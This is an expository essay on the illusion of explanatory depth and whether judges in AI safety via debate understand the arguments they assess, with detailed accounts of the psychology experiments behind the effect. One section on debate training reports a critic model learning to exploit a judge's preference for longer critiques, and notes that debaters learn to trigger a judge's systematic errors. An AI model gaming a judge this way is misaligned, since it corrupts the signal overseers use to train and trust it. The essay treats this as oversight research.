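# The illusion of explanatory depth and whether debate judges understand the arguments they judge

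## Understanding, the feeling of understanding, and why debate needs both to match

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. It shows when people try to explain the thing and then rate their understanding lower than before. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the effect in 2002. It matters for AI safety via debate, or debate for short, a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable or less informed judge, either a person or another model, decides which answer is right. The method works only if the judge can follow the arguments, and a judge who wrongly feels that they have done so can give a bad verdict and see no reason to doubt it.

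Many people would say they know how a cylinder lock, the kind on most front doors, works. They would say that the key turns the lock because its notches match. In more detail, the key slides into a metal plug that sits inside a fixed housing. Holes run from the housing down into the plug, and each hole holds two pins, one on top of the other, with a spring pressing them down. With no key in the lock, the upper pins extend from the housing into the plug and stop it turning. The right key lifts every pair until the gap between the two pins lines up with the edge of the plug, so that no pin crosses the edge and the plug can turn. A step-by-step causal account like this is called a mechanistic explanation. Someone who tries to give one and can't get past the notches learns that they knew less than they thought.

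Researchers usually measure the illusion by asking people to rate how well they understand something, most often on a seven-point scale. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* describes the standard procedure with a zipper: people rate their knowledge of how it works, try to explain it, and rate themselves again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a toilet, which people may be surprised to find hard to explain. The illusion is narrower than general overconfidence. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people in the original experiments overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or recipes.

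### Understanding as an ability

The illusion presupposes that understanding something differs from feeling that one understands it. Ylikoski (2009) distinguishes the two in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. Following Wittgenstein, he treats understanding as an ability. People who understand something know what depends on what, so they can draw correct inferences about it, including about situations that never arise. They can show this ability by controlling the thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it. Ylikoski takes explanations to be answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

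Tested understanding, unlike self-rated understanding, is how well a person does on questions that only someone who has grasped the mechanism or argument can answer. What-if questions test this by changing one part or premise and asking what would follow. For a pin tumbler lock, one such question is what would happen if a notch in the key were a millimetre too deep. That pair of pins would sit too low, the upper pin would cross the edge of the plug, and the lock would stay shut. If the notch were too shallow, the lower pin would cross the edge, and the lock would also stay shut. Another question is what would happen if a locksmith removed one pair of pins. The right key would still work, but so would any key that differed from it only at that notch. A person who has merely memorised a sentence about pins and springs will probably fail this last question.

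On this account, the more what-if questions a person can answer about something, and the more varied those questions are, the more deeply they understand it. They can also understand some aspects of it and not others. In Ylikoski's example, one owner of a personal computer knows the software, another knows the hardware, and most just use it.

The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something. Ylikoski calls it a fallible indicator of the ability to understand, because people can have the feeling without understanding and sometimes understand without the feeling. He takes from Keil the idea that it works as a signal to stop learning. Complete knowledge of even a simple object would take enormous effort, so people need some way to recognize when they know enough to get by. A rough signal is enough for daily life, where people can unlock their front doors without knowing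 about the pins in the lock. It is less adequate for a debate judge, who may reach a wrong verdict by stopping too soon.

### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

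Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not every consideration for or against the two places. That line is evidence about the rest because a strong opponent would have steered the debate towards any worse flaw.

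A theorem from complexity theory supports the idea, with an efficient algorithm as the judge. If the algorithm only checks answers, it can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If it judges debates between perfect players, it can handle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes tasks like perfect play in board games of limited length. But the algorithm always applies its rule correctly, so the theorem does not cover a judge who loses track of the argument. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

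In the original version of debate, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. In experiments, researchers usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, which lets them count how often the judge gets it right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about long science-fiction stories. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and could also ask the debaters questions.

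The same researchers introduced consultancy as the comparison condition. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and no opponent points out what the consultant leaves out. The consultant gets double the space, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly.

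Later work has kept the two conditions but changed the gap between judge and debater. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments before laypeople and weaker models. The debaters were more capable than the judges but had no hidden text. This change matters for the question of comprehension because a judge who has not read a story lacks evidence, while a layperson who reads an expert argument may have all the evidence on the page and still fail to follow it.

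### From verdict to training signal

Researchers mostly count a judge's verdicts, but in training the verdict becomes the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model in two roles: "Alice" solves a mathematics problem and "Bob" criticises the solution. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample its verdict eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training then makes whatever earned a high reward more likely.

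This makes a judge's mistakes matter more. If a judge makes the same mistake regularly, the debaters learn to bring it about, whereas a single wrong verdict only misleads people about one answer. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques kept getting longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, and debate then held up better than training without a critic. Human judges pose the same danger less directly. Their time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict human verdicts and using those models to judge most debates. A model that predicted the verdicts closely would presumably reproduce people's errors too.

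### What the judge has to follow

All this assumes that the judge follows the arguments well enough to tell which side's are better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues had raised the worry themselves, under the heading "Will humans understand the debates?"

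Their test case is a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The agents narrow their dispute to one inference about functors, which are objects of category theory. Both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that these claims imply that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows basic mathematics but not what a functor is can see that Alice is wrong.

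In Ylikoski's terms, this judge understands one aspect of the argument. They could tell that the conclusion would not follow without the premise about left adjoints, but they could not give an example of a functor. Debate needs only the first ability, so it would be unfair to demand that judges master the subject. But the judge must actually have that ability, and Irving and colleagues doubted that people can reliably check inferences stated in words they do not know. They also imagined a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. Such a judge might find each step valid without grasping the whole argument.

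A judge who doesn't understand a debate does limited harm if they know it, because they can ask for another round or decline to decide. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance an acceptable outcome but call successful lies potentially disastrous. A judge who mistakenly feels sure gives no warning that they are lost. Debate therefore needs a judge's feeling of understanding to match their actual understanding, at least when they fail to understand the arguments.

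The match between understanding and the feeling of understanding matters most when judges decide when to stop. In the original proposal, judges don't make that decision, and the example debate about a holiday continues even though the judge may already think Bali is obviously right. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide. In 33% of the mistaken verdicts in their debates, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after switching answers, so the debaters could not reply to the judge's final reasoning. A premature sense of understanding would produce this pattern, but so might overconfidence about the answer or the small penalty judges received for every extra round.

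### Two kinds of overconfidence

A judge can be too sure that she followed an argument without being too sure that her verdict is right, and vice versa. For example, a judge might believe she has followed a dispute about chemistry but be unable to answer a single what-if question about it. She chooses the debater who dodges fewer questions, says she is 60% sure, and over many debates is right 60% of the time. Her confidence in her verdicts matches her accuracy, even though she overrates her understanding.

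The reverse happens when a judge understands every step of the debate but the debaters never present the decisive evidence. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the mistakes in their debates to an honest debater who missed an important argument or passage. A judge in such a debate may understand everything that was said and still be far too confident. The judge of the functor dispute makes neither error, admitting to not knowing the concepts while being rightly sure of the verdict.

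Most debate experiments ask judges how confident they are in their verdict. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges gave probabilities that were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident at the high end. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a model judge marks each debater correct or incorrect and gives a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0, "not at all confident", to 100. A rating of 0 on this scale cannot mean a 0% chance of being right, because a judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time.

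### Measuring verdict calibration

Verdict calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often such verdicts are right. It is a property of many verdicts taken together, since a single one is just right or wrong. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

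expected calibration error = sum over groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, each at 90% confidence, and seven are right. The verdicts form a single group, so the error is the gap between 90% and 70%, or 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average, across verdicts, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Each of the seven right verdicts adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 2.50 and an average of 0.25. A judge who answered 50% every time would also score 0.25, whatever the outcomes, so by this measure the judge's confidence cancelled out the benefit of being right seven times in ten.

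When confidence is the same for every verdict, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − share correct)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

Here the Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21. The 0.04 is calibration error from overconfidence, and the judge could remove it by reporting 70% confidence every time, which would lower the Brier score to 0.21. The judge would understand the arguments no better and would still be unable to tell the seven correct verdicts from the three wrong ones. To reduce the remaining 0.21, the judge must either get more verdicts right or be more confident in the correct ones than in the wrong ones. Understanding the arguments is one way to do that, though a judge who notices a debater's evasions might manage some of it too.

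Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that judges understood an argument. Finding out requires testing them on the argument itself. One possible test is to have judges restate the argument's steps in their own words before they give a verdict. This resembles asking people to explain how a lock or a zipper works, which often lowers their opinion of their own knowledge. Researchers could then study whether judges feel they have followed arguments that they have not, and whether restating the arguments reveals this.

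## How the illusion is measured and what the experiments found

Most research on the illusion of explanatory depth still follows the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil designed for their 2002 paper. The procedure relies almost entirely on people's ratings of their own understanding, so a fall in those ratings after explaining is evidence of an illusion only if nothing else is likely to have caused it.

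### Rate, explain, rate again

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, as Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. They saw illustrated examples of how someone whose understanding deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7 would explain a crossbow. This gave everyone roughly the same standard and showed them that a high rating meant being able to explain the mechanism.

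Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and wrote explanations of four of them. Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, used a version of the original instructions, which told participants to go from the first step to the last and state how each step caused the next, "in one continuous chain from start to finish". After explaining, participants rated their understanding again.

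Participants then answered a diagnostic question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and rated their understanding again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and one of their diagnostic questions was how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber. Participants then read a short expert explanation and gave two final ratings, one of how well they had understood the device before reading and one of how well they understood it now. With only one final rating, a person who had just learned how a zipper works could report a high number, and researchers couldn't tell how little that person had known before.

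Many later experiments stop after the first explanation and re-rating, where the drop in ratings is moderate. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports an effect size of 0.49 for two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, meaning that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). When Wilson and Marsh had 69 students rate their understanding of twelve household devices, the average fell from 4.12, near the middle of the scale, to 3.40, so the students still reported some understanding.

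The finding has held up in recent work. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total. They preregistered the studies, publicly recording their plans before collecting data. They mainly wanted to know whether power makes the illusion worse, and it had only a small effect. Wilson and Marsh, whose experiment was also preregistered, caution that ratings vary a great deal from one device to another, so an average over many devices can hide the fact that some produce no illusion.

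### Mechanisms, facts, plots and recipes

Rozenblit and Keil separated the illusion from general overconfidence by also running versions of their experiment on facts, film plots and procedures. If people were just overconfident in general, their ratings should have fallen about as much for capital cities or cooking pasta as for zippers and rainbows. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and plots.

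General overconfidence therefore can't be the whole cause, though it may contribute, since ratings for facts and plots also fell somewhat. The comparison also helps with some other doubts about the method. People re-rate their knowledge of recipes and locks after the same routine, so if the routine itself lowered ratings, perhaps because being asked twice makes people cautious, it should have lowered them for recipes too.

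Candice Mills and Keil found a similar contrast in children in 2004. They ran two studies, one on devices and one on procedures, each with 48 children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade (roughly ages five to ten). The second and fourth graders lowered their ratings after trying to explain devices. The children did not show the illusion for procedures.

### Drawing a bicycle

A fall in self-rated understanding shows that people have changed their minds, but not which of their two ratings was more accurate. To find that out, researchers have to test people's understanding, and in 2006 the psychologist Rebecca Lawson devised a simple way to do this using bicycles.

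Lawson gave people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, in case poor drawing had caused their mistakes. She counted only errors that would seriously impair a bicycle. Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back wheel, which would make steering impossible. Many ran the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. Participants also rated their knowledge of how bicycles work, from 1 to 7, before and after the test.

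| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one multiple-choice error | Average self-rating before | Average self-rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about function | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but across the studies, 97% of the people who rarely or never did had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. Telling the second group in advance to think about what the pedals and chain do, and how a rider steers, did not improve their results. The experts' results show that the task was not unreasonably hard.

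Poor memory for how a bicycle looks doesn't fully explain the errors Lawson found. One participant said they knew a bike when they saw one, but people made almost as many errors when they chose between pictures, and some errors remained even when they could look at a real bicycle during the test. Someone who understood that the front wheel has to turn could also have worked out, without remembering what a bicycle looks like, that no bar can join it to the back wheel.

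People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors. The correlations between opening ratings and errors were 0.35 to 0.43 in size. Squaring them shows that the ratings account for 12% to 18% of the differences in errors, so a rating alone is a poor guide to whether someone could place a bicycle chain.

Non-experts' ratings fell by only 0.1 and 0.2, too little to rule out chance, even though around half of them had just drawn a bicycle that would not work properly. Drawing may be less demanding than writing a step-by-step explanation, which would make it easier to finish without noticing a problem. Another likely reason is that people notice when they cannot explain something, such as what happens inside a lock, more easily than they notice a mistake. Someone who draws the chain around both wheels has a complete answer and no feedback that it is wrong. If this second reason is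 right, re-rating detects missing knowledge better than false beliefs, and the size of the fall does not show how much people misunderstand.

### Regression to the mean

Wilson discusses regression to the mean as an alternative explanation to the illusion. Some people give an unusually high or low rating by accident, perhaps because they misjudged the scale, and their second rating of the same item tends to be closer to the average. Someone who rated their understanding 6 and then 5 may therefore have corrected a mistaken first rating rather than discovered a gap in their understanding.

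Regression can raise ratings as well as lower them, though. Suppose two people should both rate themselves 4, but one writes 5 by mistake and the other writes 3. If both write 4 the second time, one rating falls and the other rises, so the average stays at 4. Random slips can't lower a group's average unless researchers select people or items for their high opening ratings. Regression is a bigger problem when researchers ask who has the largest illusion, because anyone whose opening rating was too high by accident will appear to have a large one.

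The best control is a group that rates everything twice without explaining anything in between. Ethan Meyers and colleagues came close to this in two of the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, where the control group copied out an explanation instead of composing one. According to Wilson, the control group's ratings also fell, but by significantly less. Part of the usual fall may therefore come from the procedure itself or from reading an explanation, but composing one adds to it. Copying could also teach people about the device or show them how much there is to know, so the difference between the groups is only a rough estimate of the effect of explaining.

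Wilson also repeated the procedure with the same people. In the first session, 143 students rated twelve devices and explained six, and 133 of them returned seven to ten days later. Part of the drop in their ratings had lasted. In the second session, explaining lowered the ratings of some sets of devices further. If the students had only been correcting accidental errors in the first session, they should have had little left to correct in the second.

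### A different reading of the question

A participant may be answering a different question each time they rate their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Similarly, someone who says they understand zippers may mean they know what a zipper is for and how to use one. Once an experimenter asks for a causal explanation, "understand" takes on a narrower meaning. The second rating could then be lower even though both ratings were accurate.

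The comparison with recipes can't exclude this possibility. Knowing how to cook pasta means knowing the steps, so the question means much the same thing before and after someone lists them. For devices, the question means different things before and after someone tries to explain how they work.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested the objection with 83 students. After the usual training in how to use the scale, some students rated how well they understood various objects in general, while the others rated how well they understood the objects' physical and mechanical workings. All of them later explained a zipper and a manual air pump and answered a diagnostic question about each. Students who rated mechanical workings from the start lowered their ratings less, by about half a standard deviation for the zipper and nearly three quarters for the pump. For the pump, the illusion disappeared. Each comparison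 used the ratings of about 65 students, so the evidence that the illusion disappeared is weaker than the evidence that it shrank.

This is the most damaging result for the standard measure. It suggests that many people first rate how well they understand what a thing does, then later rate how well they understand how it does it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that the illusion is largely a product of this switch.

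Participants rated themselves too highly even after training with worked examples had shown them that high ratings were for detailed causal knowledge. Someone who confuses knowing what a thing is for with knowing how it works, and finds out only when asked to write down the mechanism, has still overestimated their understanding. But if a clearer question removes much of the error, the error is less serious than a large fall in ratings suggests. Similarly, debate judges asked how well they followed an argument may rate their grasp of its general drift, unless the question is about how each step supports the next.

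Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also considered whether the later ratings were too low, since people might know more about zippers than they manage to write down and judge themselves unfairly by a poor explanation. To draw out this missing knowledge, the researchers asked some students to compare each object with similar things before explaining it. These students' explanations were still shallow, and their ratings fell even more.

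### What participants think is wanted

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher expects. They might rate themselves highly at first to seem well informed, or lower their ratings later because they take the request to explain as a hint that they were boasting.

Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that self-ratings fell more for historical and social topics that people think one ought to know about. They tried to repeat this in *Understanding, fast and shallow* with 255 students, who rated their understanding of events in their country's history and explained them. This time, the desirability of knowing about a topic had no direct effect on the size of the illusion, so it is uncertain how much people inflate their first ratings because they are embarrassed about not knowing.

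Better evidence suggests that people don't lower their ratings merely to oblige the experimenter. The experts in Lawson's study raised theirs after the test by a small but statistically significant amount, so being tested does not always lower ratings. Wilson and Marsh had two assistants independently count the causal links in each explanation. A link had to include a part that acts, the action, and a part that it acts on. Ratings fell by about 0.08 of a point more for each link fewer that people wrote. Participants also estimated how complete their own explanations were, and ratings fell by about a further 0.36 of a point for every ten percentage points lower the estimate was. Someone who was just being polite would have no reason to lower their ratings more after a less complete explanation.

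The count is a limited check because its definition doesn't require a link to be correct. A person could write a long, detailed but mistaken explanation, keep a high self-rating, and look well calibrated.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

Meyers and colleagues tested whether trying to explain something lowers people's ratings of their understanding of that thing alone. In three preregistered experiments, participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell both for the item they had explained and for items they had not. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. This suggests that the drop does not come only from finding a particular gap, such as being unable to say what the slider does to the teeth.

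Failing to explain a zipper could not have shown these participants a gap in their knowledge of snow, unless it prompted them to go over the other items in their heads. Otherwise, they must have drawn some broader conclusion. They may have decided that they generally understand less than they thought. They may have realised that the scale measures knowledge of mechanisms and applied this stricter reading to every item, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's results would suggest. Or failure may simply have made them feel less sure of themselves.

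Wilson raises two objections to the design. First, participants explained one item and then re-rated all the items on one page, which invited them to compare them. In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, participants re-rated each item alone, right after explaining it. Second, the main analysis tested explained and unexplained items separately and did not account for how much ratings differ between items. It could therefore show that both kinds of rating fell but not which fell more, and Meyers and colleagues themselves warned against that comparison.

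Wilson and Marsh compared devices that people had explained with devices they had not. Each participant rated their understanding of twelve devices, explained six of them, re-rating each one after explaining it, and finally re-rated the other six. Half the participants explained one set of six and half explained the other, so a difference between the sets could not produce the result. Initial ratings were about the same for explained and unexplained devices, but ratings then fell more for the unexplained ones. The published averages imply a fall of roughly half a point for explained devices and nine tenths of a point for unexplained ones.

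Wilson and Marsh had predicted that the effect would carry over to unexplained devices, but Wilson had expected it to be weaker there. An earlier dissertation by Scott Roeder had found a weaker effect when one group re-rated what it had explained and a different group re-rated what it had not. The order of tasks in the newer experiment may account for some of the difference. Participants re-rated the explained devices after three or four explanations on average, but re-rated the unexplained ones only after struggling through all six explanations. They may also have recovered some confidence in the explained devices by managing to write something about them.

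The quality of people's explanations predicted how far their ratings fell for the devices they explained, but not for the other devices. The experiment had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Taken at face value, the results suggest that ratings fall for two reasons. One is fairly specific and depends on how well the explanation went. The other is a general loss of confidence that extends to things the person has not examined.

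Doubt that spreads in this way may still make people's self-ratings more accurate. If someone overrates their understanding of every device in the house, one failure could correct all of those ratings. Wilson and Marsh see some promise in this but say people may overgeneralise. Someone who understands toasters well and printers badly might fail to explain the printer and then lower both ratings by the same amount. Their average rating would be more realistic, but the ratings would still show the same gap between the two devices. Self-ratings alone can't establish whether this happens. A researcher would also have to test people's understanding of each item, including some they know well, and check whether the ratings fall only for items they had overrated.

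For the same reason, a drop in one person's rating of a single item is weak evidence that they found a gap in their knowledge of it. The procedure was designed to show that groups of people overestimate their understanding, and it is better at that than at identifying what any one person doesn't understand.

### The 2026 dispute over the word "illusion"

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), Keil, Richard Shiffrin and Stephen Stigler argue that scientists, too, usually believe they understand more than they do. They list nine overlapping illusions. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, and the second is the belief that the best experts fully understand something even if you don't. Their main example is linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, which most scientists use and believe they understand.

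In a reply to the essay, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) objects that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. He would reserve the term for narrower cases, such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanations or do not realise how limited those explanations are in scope. In another reply, Haaf et al. argue that the essay is itself imprecise in places, including on regression to the mean, and that this imprecision could encourage the illusions the essay warns about.

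Heck's restriction fits the experiments on devices well. Someone who can explain a zipper only as far as the interlocking teeth is under an illusion if they rated their understanding a 5, but not if they rated it a 2. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is designed to detect this mismatch between rating and performance, but it depends on people noticing how poor their explanation was.

An essay by Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil describes a case in which Isaac Newton apparently did not notice that his own explanation was wrong. In the 1690s he had to say which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation of why it was right would have given false answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Asking him to explain his answer produced a fluent account with no sign of trouble, but a what-if question about a different set of dice could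 have exposed the mistake.

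## Why understanding feels deeper than it is

Newton got the right answer to the dice problem, which may have made his explanation seem right too. People who use zippers every day are in a similar position, since a zipper closes whether or not they know what the slider does. Psychologists have proposed several causes for the illusion of explanatory depth. In most of them, people mistake something they do have, such as skill in using a device or access to someone who understands it, for their own understanding of the mechanism. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, researchers still do not definitively know how the illusion works, and several causes may operate at once.

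### Knowing what a thing does

The level-confusion account holds that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Part of the evidence comes from Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who found that the illusion shrank when students rated their grasp of mechanical workings from the start. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) had already found a similar effect by asking some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* recounts that people who read the wording about parts gave lower initial ratings and showed a smaller illusion.

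Another of Alter and colleagues' experiments fits the level-confusion account less well. Before the usual procedure, participants explained either why or how they do everyday things, such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. Thinking about why should draw attention to purposes, and thinking about how, to details. The task changed the size of the illusion but did not affect opening ratings, where the mistake should occur if the account is right. This may be because people explain how they get dressed by listing actions, which need not bring any mechanism to mind.

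The 2024 experiments in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* measured how people rate their own understanding, without asking them to explain anything. In one, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler, a kite and an air fryer. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for students who saw whole devices and 4.22 for those who saw the parts. The difference appeared for every device except the spray bottle.

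The pictures of parts may have made students think about mechanisms instead of uses. But students may also have seen parts they did not recognise and sensibly concluded that they knew less than they had thought. The researchers therefore dropped the pictures and had 381 students rate the same devices. While rating them, two groups also answered true-or-false questions about other things. One group judged claims about function, such as the claim that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. The other judged claims about mechanisms, such as the claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A control group only rated the devices.

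| What students saw or did | Average self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Pictures of whole devices | 5.37 |
| Pictures of exposed parts | 4.22 |
| No pictures, no statements | 5.11 |
| No pictures, statements about function | 5.10 |
| No pictures, statements about mechanisms | 4.84 |

The function and control groups gave almost identical ratings, which suggests that people think about function by default. But the statements about mechanisms lowered ratings by only about a quarter of a point, while the pictures lowered them by more than a full point, so much of the pictures' effect may have come from the unfamiliar parts. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, and students may have lowered their ratings because they had just struggled with a quiz. The researchers suggest checking this by giving people difficult mathematics problems instead.

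They also predict that someone who knows a device's mechanism better than its purpose will rate their understanding higher after thinking about mechanisms. This result would be hard to explain in any other way. Such devices are rare, but the researchers give the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose precise function archaeologists still do not know.

Confusing function with mechanism cannot fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil called the confusion a small factor. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who tested only two devices, gave the confusion a much larger role.

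A broader version of the account does cover tides. Someone who knows that the moon causes tides may think they also know how, until a child asks why most coasts have two high tides a day. Knowing the names of parts can mislead people in the same way. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of believing we understand how memories form because we know the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain region needed for this process. The broader version is harder to test, because almost any shallow knowledge could count as knowledge at the wrong level.

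### Parts in plain view

A person looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel and work out how pedalling moves the bike. Later they may remember understanding it but forget that they needed to see the bicycle to do so. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people mistake what they can work out by looking at an object for knowledge they already have. In support of this, they found that people initially rated their understanding much higher for devices with a large share of visible parts.

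This finding also counts against level confusion. If seeing a mechanism makes people think about mechanisms, and doing so lowers their ratings, they should give lower ratings to devices whose parts they can see. But devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so a can opener may get a higher rating than a television because it really is easier to understand. The correlation shows that people feel more confident about devices with visible parts, but it doesn't show that their confidence is misplaced.

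Lawson's bicycle study provides better evidence of misplaced confidence. Almost all of a bicycle's parts are visible, yet around half of her moderately confident non-experts drew one that would not work. People evidently can be familiar with an object without having stored its details. When the psychologists Nickerson and Adams showed people fifteen drawings of a US penny, fewer than half picked the only accurate one. People have little reason to memorise a penny if they can look at one whenever they need to.

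Devices with visible parts tend to get higher ratings, but pictures of exposed parts lowered ratings. Perhaps people are reassured by parts they have often watched working, and the inside of a stapler is new to them. To test this, researchers could let people use two versions of the same device, one with a transparent case, and then test their understanding with the device out of sight. Even if visible parts inflate ratings, they cannot explain every case. Gaviria and Corredor's students lowered their ratings by about a point after trying to explain events in Colombian history, which have no parts to look at.

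### Explanations without an end point

People usually notice at once when they do not know a capital city, because no name comes to mind. Gaps in an explanation are rarely so obvious. Someone explaining how the heart pumps blood can say that it squeezes, and stop there. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that an explanation of the circulatory system might be a few sentences for first graders or a doctoral thesis on one small part of it. Since no explanation is complete, people decide for themselves when they have said enough.

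In everyday life, people seldom find out that they stopped short of understanding how something works. Few ever have to explain a lock to anyone, and if theirs jams, they can call a locksmith.

Mattes and Pieschl tested whether people would judge their explanations more accurately if they knew what a complete one required. They asked 166 people questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes and how tornadoes form. Before and after writing each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that it was good. Two raters then scored the answers from 0 to 7 using a rubric, on which listing isolated elements earned a 1 and showing how all the important elements depended on one another earned a 7. Participants answered two questions without seeing the rubric and two more after learning how it worked.

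Once participants knew the rubric, their confidence matched their scores more closely. Everyone saw the rubric in the second half, so practice might have helped. But in one of the two samples, the researchers also compared separate groups and found similar results. People seem to overrate their explanations partly because they hold them to a low standard. Still, someone who thinks a short answer is good enough may simply disagree with a rater who wants a full causal account.

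If people overrate their understanding because nobody tests it, they should do so less in subjects they have had to explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* contains evidence on both sides. The illusion was about half a point smaller among students who had taken a university course in Colombian history. In earlier work by Matthew Fisher and Keil, however, graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how WiFi works. The graduates had presumably sat exams in their subject, but they may have remembered understanding it without noticing how much they had since forgotten. If so, being tested reduces the illusion only for a while.

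### Other people's knowledge

Nobody can learn everything they depend on. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes how cognitive scientists use brain scans with only a modest grasp of the signal processing behind them, because they have good reason to trust the specialists. According to the community-of-knowledge account, people do not keep this borrowed knowledge separate from their own, so they feel they understand something better when they know that someone else understands it.

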